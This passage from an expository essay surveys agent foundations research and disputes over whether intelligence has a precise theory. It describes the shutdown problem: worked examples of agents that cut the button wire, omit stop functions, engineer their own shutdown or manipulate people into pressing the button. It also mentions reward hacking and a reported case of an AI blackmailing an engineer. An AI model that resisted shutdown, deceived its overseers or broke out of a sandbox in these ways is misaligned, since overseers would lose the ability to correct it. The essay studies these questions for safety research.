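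Theorists have made the least progress on identifying a trained network's goal and beliefs. Kosoy has results for agents that value things they cannot observe, such as the number of people with malaria, but the designer of such an agent has to supply the values. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's group, starts from the trained network instead. One of its researchers describes a plan to track the structure that appears in a network during training and use it to estimate how likely the network is to fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. The plan would not require anyone to identify a utility function or a list of hypotheses, or to wait for a rare failure to turn up in tests. ARC still has to find a way to make such estimates for a powerful model, and someone would have to specify which inputs to consider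 and what counts as a catastrophe.

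## Whether intelligence has a precise theory, and whether theory has come first elsewhere

People who want formal groundwork to come first assume that intelligence has a theory exact enough to build on, and that researchers can find it before the technology arrives. Researchers can't finish the groundwork if intelligence is too irregular for such a theory, and they will probably finish it too late if theories usually appear after the machines they explain.

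### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo named the first of these assumptions "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo doubted the assumption and compared three properties that people use to describe and predict things: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence.

Physicists define momentum exactly, as mass times velocity. If a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg trolley and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the trolleys are made of. Biologists have just as much need for the concept of fitness, but they cannot calculate an organism's fitness from a few simpler traits, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. Realists, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence to be more like momentum than fitness,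 so they are inclined to think that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence, or that there is one ideal decision theory. Ngo did not count AIXI as such a framework, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple theory of biology.

His main reason for doubt was that intelligence is messy in both brains and neural networks. He admitted that human minds can handle many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a general principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and this does not make fitness any easier to formalise.

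### Fitness has equations too

Several people replied that Ngo had picked a poor example. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models, and that fitness is well defined once someone has said what counts as a descendant. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, mentioned the Price equation. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, the equation gives the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next:

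$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of offspring, and the covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. Suppose half the mice in a population have 8 cm tails and leave one offspring each, while the other half have 10 cm tails and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average tail length increases by half a centimetre, from 9 to 9.5 cm.

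The equation is exact, but someone has to supply the one and the three, which depend on cats, winters and the other factors Ngo had in mind. The theory of agents may turn out the same way. The inequality for the machine that seizes its reward is also exact, but nobody can determine the quantities it requires by inspecting a trained network.

Abram Demski objected that the dispute hardly mattered for MIRI's research, and he thought MIRI's position was closer to "rationality is like fitness". Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) quotes him denying that there is a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on foundations because, even after accepting this, he was still confused. He thought biologists should want to invent the theory of evolution even if fitness is a loose notion, because the theory explains so many similarities between animals.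 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher on the other side of the dispute, more or less accepted that studying evolution is not the best use of most biologists' time.

Filan held something like the view Ngo was describing. He expected a theory of reasoning with limited computing power that would be about as neat as electromagnetism. He later withdrew the comment, and when Demski pressed him, he said he was unsure whether the theory would be closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics.

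Kosoy argued that people should expect simple theories of general things and complicated descriptions of particular ones. No short equation gives the coastline of Africa, one arbitrary continent among many, but a fairly simple theory of planets could describe which coastlines are possible. A human brain is a particular thing, like the coastline. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, so it could be simple even if each mind is messy. She added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because it is what allows anyone to find the right physics. Ngo was not convinced that this made rationality simple. He replied that mathematics allows people to analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complex than the game.

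One objection is that, even if Kosoy is right, people who worry about AI need to understand particular systems. She replies that the theory they need depends on the hazard. Aircraft designers seldom need particle physics, but they need mechanics if the wings might break, chemistry if the fuel might explode, and electromagnetism if lightning might strike. She thinks the danger from AI comes from the tendency of any strong optimiser to exploit a target that is slightly wrong. Because that tendency is so general, safety in her view depends on the most general theory.

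The evidence from current models is mixed. Reward hacking fits her description well, but the blackmail by Claude does not, because a general theory of optimisers would not have revealed the gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues suspect.

Another commenter argued that even a perfectly clear problem can have messy solutions. To multiply two 2-by-2 tables of numbers in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. By applying his trick repeatedly to blocks of a larger table, a programmer can reduce the work for an $n$-by-$n$ table from about $n^3$ steps to

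$$n^{\log_2 7}\approx n^{2.81}$$

Later methods get the exponent below 2.4 but are far more complicated. "Algorithms don't get simpler as they get better", the commenter wrote. Kosoy answered that mathematicians still understand these methods, because they can say how much computation each one needs and may one day prove a limit on further improvement. She expected a similar theory of intelligence, describing how ability depends on computing power and the complexity of the program. Such a theory would be valuable, but someone could know all of it and still be unable to predict what a particular network would do.

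### The limit of perfect intelligence

By 2020 the exchange with Demski had led Ngo to restate his objection. He thought he had confused understanding how a thing functions with understanding what it is. For example, physicists learned how voltage, current and resistance relate in a circuit before anyone knew that a current is a flow of electrons. Learning this later explained cases that had puzzled people who thought only about circuits. Ngo had supposed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, and now saw that it was trying to find out what intelligence is.

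He now objected to MIRI's method, which was mostly to study intelligence in the limit by asking what a perfect reasoner would do. He wrote that the core disagreement was about how much people can learn about the AI systems that worry them from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

Einstein learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived forever or had any number of children. He thought "perfect fitness" made no sense even to someone who knew the theory of evolution. A camel is fitter than a seal in a desert but much less fit in the sea. Similarly, one mind can be more intelligent than another without there being a perfect mind that both approach.

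Demski partly agreed. He said that agent foundations researchers had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and were trying to break it down. His example was logical induction, a MIRI method by which a reasoner gradually improves its beliefs about mathematical statements. But he accepted that the researchers usually start with an ideal and try to make it more realistic. Ngo replied that this would achieve little if the ideal was incoherent, and suggested that if AIXI is not worth studying, its time-limited version probably isn't either. Demski did not much like that version, which he compared to "trying to stuff an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". He defended the general approach with the example of probability theory, which began with idealised gambling and is useful almost everywhere.

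An idealized model is a good guide when people can estimate how far real things depart from it. The model of a pendulum without air is useful because air resistance changes the swing only slightly, and a physicist can calculate the difference. Nobody has a comparable estimate for minds, and the idealized model is sometimes misleading, as with the proof-searching agent that takes five dollars instead of ten.

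In a 2025 comment on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to realism about rationality. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't give his reasons there, so the comment shows that an informed critic can change his mind but adds no new argument.

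### Building on a loose theory

Shah had a different worry, that a theory of rationality would not be exact enough to support anything far removed from it. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer works because the one below is almost perfectly reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the machine adds numbers. A search engine depends on logic gates through such layers, though it would be hopeless to explain it in terms of gates.

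Shah argued that a loose theory supports only conclusions about one step away from it. For example, doctors can infer from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah thought safe AI was further than that from MIRI's theories, because the theories would have to change how people do machine learning, and those changes would then have to make AI safe. Demski agreed that this was a better statement of the disagreement. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Ngo doubted that a neat theory could exist, while Shah doubted that the theory would help much in aligning AI.

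Filan thought people had built a good deal on loose theories. His examples were management advice, which raises the productivity of firms in developing countries, and theories of liberty, which the founders of the United States used to design a government. He conceded that neither result was reliable enough for someone with strict standards of security, and Shah replied that both were only one step from the theory. Filan also noted that a layer can be built to tolerate faults in the layer below. For example, a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for a certain rate of failure.

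David Manheim argued in reply to Rice that people can build on a theory if they know how wrong it is. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can begin to estimate the error, so they can use the assumption to analyse whole markets. Behavioural economics describes individuals more accurately but is less useful for markets, because nobody can say how its errors add up. This seems a better standard than counting steps, although Rice and Manheim still counted steps in the paper that sets out their four arguments for the research. The theory of agents currently does poorly by Manheim's standard, because nobody knows how far a trained network departs from any of the ideal agents.

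Shah conceded that if people must have everything right by a certain moment, trial and error looks worse and even a loose theory becomes more valuable. He was still not convinced that MIRI's research was the right response. Shah had also described MIRI as confident that the theory would come in time to affect real systems, but Demski said he did not share that confidence. He supported the research largely because he thought nobody could align AI with high confidence without better understanding.

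### How anyone could test a theory of agents

A theory of agents is also unusually hard to check. A mathematician can prove that everything meeting some definition of "agent" has a certain property, but not that the definition fits the systems people are worried about. Altair cannot experiment on very powerful agents either, because they do not exist and would be too dangerous to create for the purpose. He does not think that present AI models display what he is trying to understand. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and has never felt that his next step should be an experiment.

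Altair thinks that scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but that with AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They want to know what will happen, for example what fraction of systems will come to seek resources and power. He believes the answer already follows from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

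He compares this to the study of computation. In the 1930s Alonzo Church defined computation using rules for rewriting formulas, and Alan Turing defined it using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions look very different, but the same functions are computable under both. Such agreement between independent attempts is good evidence that a formal definition captures an informal idea, which no theorem can prove. Agent foundations has had no such success yet, and Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

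An anonymous critic, who does not work on AI safety, doubted that experiments were irrelevant. For every simplified model that captures a complicated system, the critic wrote, there are a million similar-looking ones that do not, and one can tell them apart only with evidence. Humans are available for study, and experiments on current AI are cheap. If a theory explains nothing about either humans or current AI, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI, which may also be messy. Even working out which parts of a system's behaviour are agent-like requires data.

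Altair replied that he had meant only the kind of experiments people run on neural networks, and that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. He intends to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after a little over three years he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims. This is a fair answer for a young project, but it leaves people who are deciding whether to rely on the project to judge it by its researchers' taste.

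Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, in which physicists study energies that no one can reach, and asked to see a prediction. Cole Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would do reasonably well at continuing sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training, and it seems that they do. He also mentioned work by Peter Bloem, which he had not yet examined, in which training a model first on similar artificial data made it better at predicting text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. Someone who knew nothing of Solomonoff might have made the same prediction as Wyeth, because language models are good at continuing patterns, so the result is weak evidence for the theory.

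### What people knew when

If a theory of agents is possible, history might show whether to expect it early or late. In these four cases the order differs.

| Subject | What people could do | When the theory came |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Pascal and Fermat calculated fair stakes in games of chance in 1654 | Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933 |
| Steam power | Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712 | Carnot analysed ideal engines in 1824, and others stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850 |
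| Computing | Engineers built general-purpose electronic computers in the 1940s | Church and Turing defined computation in 1936 |
| Nuclear energy | Physicists started a reactor in 1942 and exploded a bomb in 1945 | Physicists explained fission in 1939 |

Mathematicians proved important theorems about probability, and insurers used it to set premiums, for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov wrote a short list of rules defining exactly what a probability is. His rules left the odds of a dice throw unchanged, but they let mathematicians handle cases where intuition had been unreliable, such as infinite sequences of throws.

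Steam engines are the usual example of practice coming first. James Watt greatly improved them in the 1760s without thermodynamics. What Sadi Carnot's work later gave engineers was a limit that no design can beat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives it off at $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

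With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C (423 and 313 kelvin), a steam engine can turn at most 26% of its heat into work. Tinkering with valves could not have revealed this limit, because any engine that fell short might simply have been badly built. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that people harnessed energy on an enormous scale before they had a precise concept of it, and he hoped that a precise concept of intelligence would also come with time. That order of events counts against the claim that theory comes first.

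Computing is the best example of theory coming first. Altair notes that people invented the first fully general programming languages before building computers that could run them, and have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building the machines. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation if they had believed the world depended on it.

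Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this. As dsj remembered the standard biography, Turing was trying to answer a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether some procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, the theory did come first, but nobody had planned it as groundwork for building computers, and its usefulness for that was partly luck. It is also unclear how much engineers needed the theory. Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, a century before Turing's paper, and Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without drawing on Turing's work.

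### Whether machine learning is alchemy

Researchers argued publicly about this history in December 2017. In a speech accepting a prize at the field's main conference for a ten-year-old paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi complained that machine learning had become alchemy. He said alchemists had made real advances in metalworking, glass and dyes but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to explain why the methods work.

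Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He answered that engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. As a warning, he added that researchers in his own field had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, partly because other methods had better theory.

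The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Both wanted explanations, and Rahimi was asking for small experiments as well as theorems. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had said that it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 researchers at MIT added noise to make the signals unstable again, and the networks still trained faster than networks without the technique. The accepted explanation was apparently wrong, as Rahimi had suspected it might be, though engineers had still benefited from the technique. For safety, the error matters more than the benefit, since people who do not know why a method works cannot tell when it will stop working.

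### Whether the cases suit the conclusion

LeCun counted the computer as a machine that came before its science, while Altair counts computation as a case where theory came first. Both choices are defensible, because "computer science" includes both Turing's paper and everything people learned later by programming. Since the same case can support either side, lists of cases are weak evidence.

The anonymous critic thought Altair's examples suffered from selection, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The critic also suspected that computation might be nearly unique among intuitive ideas in how well it was formalised. A commenter called aysja replied with a list of ideas that came from thought and mathematics, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction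 that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the few successes of pure thought account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that those ideas became established only because scientists then checked them. This is the most important difference between the two. It means that ideas produced by Altair's approach would still have to be checked later, but it is not a fatal objection to the approach.

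Ngo noticed the same problem with examples in the original debate. A commenter imagined two groups of early astronomers, one looking for a simple rule behind the planets' motion and one insisting that nature is too complicated. The first group wrongly believed that planets move in circles, but its successors found the rule. Ngo agreed about planets and asked what would happen if the two groups were studying what makes people happy, or which new companies succeed. In those fields, the first group might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions while the second learned from experiments, so choosing planets as the example already assumes that intelligence is like physics.

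Mateusz Bagiński suggested a case in between. Biologists had measured that an animal's energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its mass, so that an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later set out to explain this observation, and derived the rule from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies through the body. Bagiński thought nobody yet knew whether the theory of agents would be more like this or more like the theory of computation.

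### When the first failure is final

Most of these precedents have another weakness as a guide to dangerous AI, which is that people could learn from the failures. Steam boilers burst and killed people, but others examined the wreckage and built better boilers. The first premise of the case for groundwork is that a mistake with a smarter-than-human system might leave nobody able to do this.

Nuclear physics is the closest precedent for theory coming first. Altair points out that physicists got the first nuclear reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by starting a chain of reactions between nitrogen nuclei. Nobody could have settled that question by trial and error, because a failure would have been final. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning gas would lose energy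 faster than the reactions could supply it, so the fire would go out.

The physicists relied on measurement as well as theory. A nucleus behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb, so they could safely measure its properties and calculate what large numbers of nuclei would do together. Before building the first reactor, Enrico Fermi's group measured a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction, then monitored the neutrons as they added layers to the reactor. The theory still had gaps. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. But it reacted, the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

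This case supports doing the theory first when a failure would be final. The theory was trustworthy because people could test the parts without risking the whole. AI allows this only if small, safe models follow the same laws as large, dangerous ones. Engineers who measure trends across models assume that they do. Altair does not expect to see the behaviour that matters in present models, so he has to do without that kind of measurement.

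### Deep learning without a theory

The nearest precedent for future AI is present AI, and here people have built first and explained later. A simple calculation shows how far behind the explanation was. Statisticians have a standard guarantee for a learner that chooses one rule from $K$ possible rules after seeing $n$ random examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new examples differs from the error rate on the training examples by no more than

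$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a network has a million connections, each stored as a 32-bit number. There are then $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. If the developer trains it on 50,000 pictures, the formula limits the difference to about 15. Since an error rate is between 0 and 1, this is no guarantee. To bring the limit down to 0.05, the developer would need more than four billion pictures. Yet networks of this kind trained on 50,000 pictures classify new pictures well.

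In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a better way of counting the possibilities would not be enough to explain why image networks work on new pictures. They replaced the labels on a standard set of 50,000 pictures with random ones, so that a dog might be labelled as a ship. Ordinary image networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, though this did not help them label new pictures. The same kind of network can therefore memorise nonsense or learn something real, and what it is able to fit does not determine which will happen. The explanation also has to involve the data and the way training searches among the possibilities.

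In the debate about realism, Shah said he knew of no theory that gave usefully tight guarantees for deep learning's main successes. Kosoy thought this was because the field was young. She wrote that people had built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics, and that trial and error can work without being the only way. Her opponent in the argument about multiplying tables thought some complicated things might also just be hard to prove anything about. In 2024, Ngo still regarded the lack of understanding as a core barrier. He wrote in *Defining alignment research* that people do not understand neural networks well enough to say many meaningful things about how they function, and called for research into principled explanations of deep learning.

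Developers have found regularities by measurement. Since about 2020 they have been able to train a few small networks and predict fairly accurately how well a much larger one will predict text. In terms of Ngo's example, this is like knowing how voltage relates to current before anyone had heard of electrons. It is a real law about the technology, and companies have spent a great deal of money relying on it. But it gives only the average error in predicting text, and a developer can't use that to work out whether the model will blackmail an engineer.

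Work from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Singular learning theory applies to real networks only within limits, and the theories that the AI Security Institute and the Alignment Research Center want are still largely plans. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer aim for a complete account.

It is too early to conclude that no theory is coming. Carnot's analysis appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came only in 2012. But steam engines improved slowly, and an engine built in 1820 was still the same kind of machine as one built in 1712. In the 14 years since 2012, neural networks have gone from labelling photographs to solving open problems in mathematics. If a theory of neural networks took half as long to arrive as thermodynamics did, it would still describe systems that people had stopped building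 decades earlier.

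## What the formal programme has produced, and how experts judged it

Researchers have worked on agent foundations since 2013, long enough for others to judge the field by its results and not only by historical analogy. Two good test cases are MIRI's work on the shutdown problem, which bears directly on safety but ended without a solution, and logical induction, which largely solved the problem it addressed but is less directly connected to safety.

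### Paying an agent to accept its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

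He later joined three MIRI researchers to study the problem more exactly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They concentrated on the crudest correction, switching the agent off, and looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
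2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds new agents and subsystems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 2 if the programmers press the button, and there is a one-half chance that they press it. The agent then expects 6 units overall. If cutting the wire to the button lowers its utility by 1 but guarantees that it keeps running, it expects 9 units from doing so, and it cuts the wire.

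The designers could add a bonus of 8 whenever someone presses the button. The agent then gets 10 either way, and cutting the wire would reduce this to 9. But the bonus has to be exact. With a bonus of 12, a press would be worth 14, so the agent would prefer that the button be pressed. If it could not reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

A fixed payment would also go out of date. An agent that won the lottery might expect 50 from running on, and would start protecting itself again. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the payment for each action $a$ the agent might take:

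$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a]$$

Here $U_N$ measures how well the agent achieves its normal goal, and $U_S$ measures how well it shuts down. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction term shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any $U_N$ to make a press more or less likely. Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

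### What the payment does not fix

That certainty gives the agent no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the wire comes loose and repairing it would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.1. From running normally, the agent expects 10 if it leaves the wire loose and 9.9 if it repairs it. The payment gives it the same totals when the button is pressed, so the agent leaves the wire loose.

The same thing happens when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose a function that stops the machines on command would cost 0.1 to write, and that a shutdown without it would be a disaster worth −1,000:

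| | With the stop function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Someone presses it, before payment | 2 | −1,000 |
| Payment | 7.9 | 1,010 |
| Someone presses it, after payment | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent omits the stop function because the payment fully offsets the disaster. The researchers proved that it does this however small the saving and however great the harm, so the fourth requirement fails completely.

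The third requirement fails too. Suppose an agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Then heads is the only case without a press, and the payment raises the value of tails to match it, at 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. In a more dangerous setting, such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

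They thought a different treatment of hypothetical choices might fix the coin problem, but that the missing stop function was a nearly fundamental problem with the method. They also could not say exactly what a safe shutdown is, since machinery that stops suddenly may endanger people nearby. They did not expect anyone to fit this sort of button to a real agent. They used it as a small model of the incentives they wanted to avoid, and they left the problem "wide open".

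They had also considered two simpler remedies. One was to penalise deception, but an agent that still gains from misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

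This is mostly a negative result, but it is the kind of progress Yudkowsky valued most. Anyone who proposes an off switch for a utility maximiser can now check the proposal against the loose wire, the stop function and the coin. The result is less informative about a trained network, which may not have a utility function that anyone could add a compensating term to.

### What later work has proved

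Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues returned to uncertainty in 2017 with the off-switch game. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10, and a person can tell which. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person lets only the good plan go ahead, so waiting is worth 3 on average and the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out the limits of such results. If the robot can get the same information some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a good model of what people want can do better by sometimes disobeying. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took a different approach, making some learning algorithms safely interruptible, so that frequent interruptions do not distort what they learn. That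 guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who calls the shutdown problem more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, proved a general version of the example with 10 and 2. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button.

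Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but doubts that it shows dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. He argues that an AI asked to shut down likewise learns that people expect something bad to happen, and might comply if it cared about them at all. Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training leaves behaviour in unfamiliar situations entirely open. He replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Both objections concern the theorems' assumptions rather than their proofs, so anyone who uses the theorems to argue for catastrophe has to show separately that a capable AI might care very little about what people ask of it.

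Thornley's own remedy is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length, so that it never prefers a longer life to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button. The agents learned to choose among the possible game lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that choosing the length at random makes an agent achieve less. If an agent can reach one coin before shutdown and 99 by delaying it, an ordinary agent collects 99, while one that picks between the two lengths at random averages 50. The loss can be arbitrarily large. It is acceptable where people want the agent to stop, but often nobody minds if the agent carries on.

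*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across environments where an agent can switch itself off, rewire its own reward and earn reward from outcomes people consider catastrophic. Nayebi instead proposes five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights make the higher-priority scores dominate. For example, if the other scores can change by at most 85 points between two actions, giving 86 points for waiting for approval ensures that the agent always waits. In a game with one decision, this provably satisfies every requirement except the one about new agents, which does not arise. It also requires a person to approve every action.

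A developer would have to train approximations of these scores. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. The guarantee for a series of $T$ decisions, which also covers new agents, is much weaker, because it multiplies the errors by

$$\frac{\gamma^{-T}-1}{\gamma^{-1}-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to one now. The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain later. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$, while the possible later gain is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, ten decisions already multiply the errors by about 1.1 billion. The single-decision result is a real advance on 2015, but the longer one gives no useful assurance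 about a trained agent working through a long task.

Others would make shutdown the AI's goal. Goldstein (2024) argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such an AI would act as a tripwire, because if it escaped human control it would switch itself off and do no harm. The 2015 objection was that it might manipulate people into switching it off, which Goldstein considers less serious than it sounds. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a proof that if AIs are kept in an inner sandbox with the button just outside, a weaker AI will break out and press the button before anyone builds a dangerous one, and the developers will stop there. The proof assumes that the developers have anticipated every dangerous ability, that abilities do not suddenly jump, and that the AI actually pursues shutdown. It also assumes that people don't carry on regardless, which no theorem about agents could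 establish.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction addresses logical uncertainty, the problem illustrated by the machine with two chutes. For example, nobody has calculated the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, but a sensible reasoner would give a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7.

Two MIRI papers from early 2016 each addressed part of this problem. *Inductive Coherence* presented a method that respects the logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of claims that exclude one another never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* presented a method that learns from patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π considers a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Soares reports that the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible. *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant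 and four colleagues released that September, presented a method that does both.

They describe the reasoner as setting prices in a market. Each day it posts a price between 0 and 1 for various mathematical statements, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The price is the reasoner's probability. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps proving theorems. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the posted prices, and each must choose its trades fairly quickly (in time that grows no faster than some power of the day's number). After $n$ days a trader's holdings are worth

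$$W_n(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\phi}T_i(\phi)\,[\,v(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\,]$$

where $T_i(\phi)$ is the number of shares in statement $\phi$ it bought on day $i$ (negative if it sold), and $P_i(\phi)$ is the price. The value $v(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false, under any assignment of truth values that is consistent with what the program has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its worth never falls below some fixed floor but has no ceiling. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

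For instance, suppose the reasoner prices a statement and its negation at 0.60 each. A trader can sell one share of each for 1.20 and will have to pay out exactly 1, whichever is true. If the reasoner did this every day, the trader would gain 0.20 a day without risk. Or suppose the reasoner always charges 0.50 for the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader that sells these shares, and waits for old bets to settle before making new ones, will gain about 0.40 per share on average if sevens keep turning up a tenth of the time. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to let its price approach 0.10, unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

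Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists and that every logical inductor has many desirable properties. Its price for each statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high probability by the time it comes up, even when the proofs are far too long to have been found by then. It can also handle statements about its own prices, such as "today's price for this statement is below 0.5". That statement is true if the price is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so a reasoner that could only be certain it was true or certain it was false would always be wrong. A logical inductor's prices for such statements approach 0.5.

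The algorithm used in the existence proof is far too slow to be practical. On day $n$ it simulates the first $n$ programs on a list of all possible traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches by brute force for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. To enforce the budgets, it has to check every consistent combination of truth values, and 100 statements can have about $10^{30}$ such combinations.

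More computing power would not remove every difficulty, because the guarantees concern what happens eventually, and there is no general rule for calculating how long that takes. With such a rule, a computer could wait until a price was nearly final and use it to tell provable statements from refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do in every case.

### Seventeen reviews, nine of them published

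In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, and received five papers or results. According to Soares, twelve people were to review them. They were Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, also reviewed the unpublished result on logical induction.

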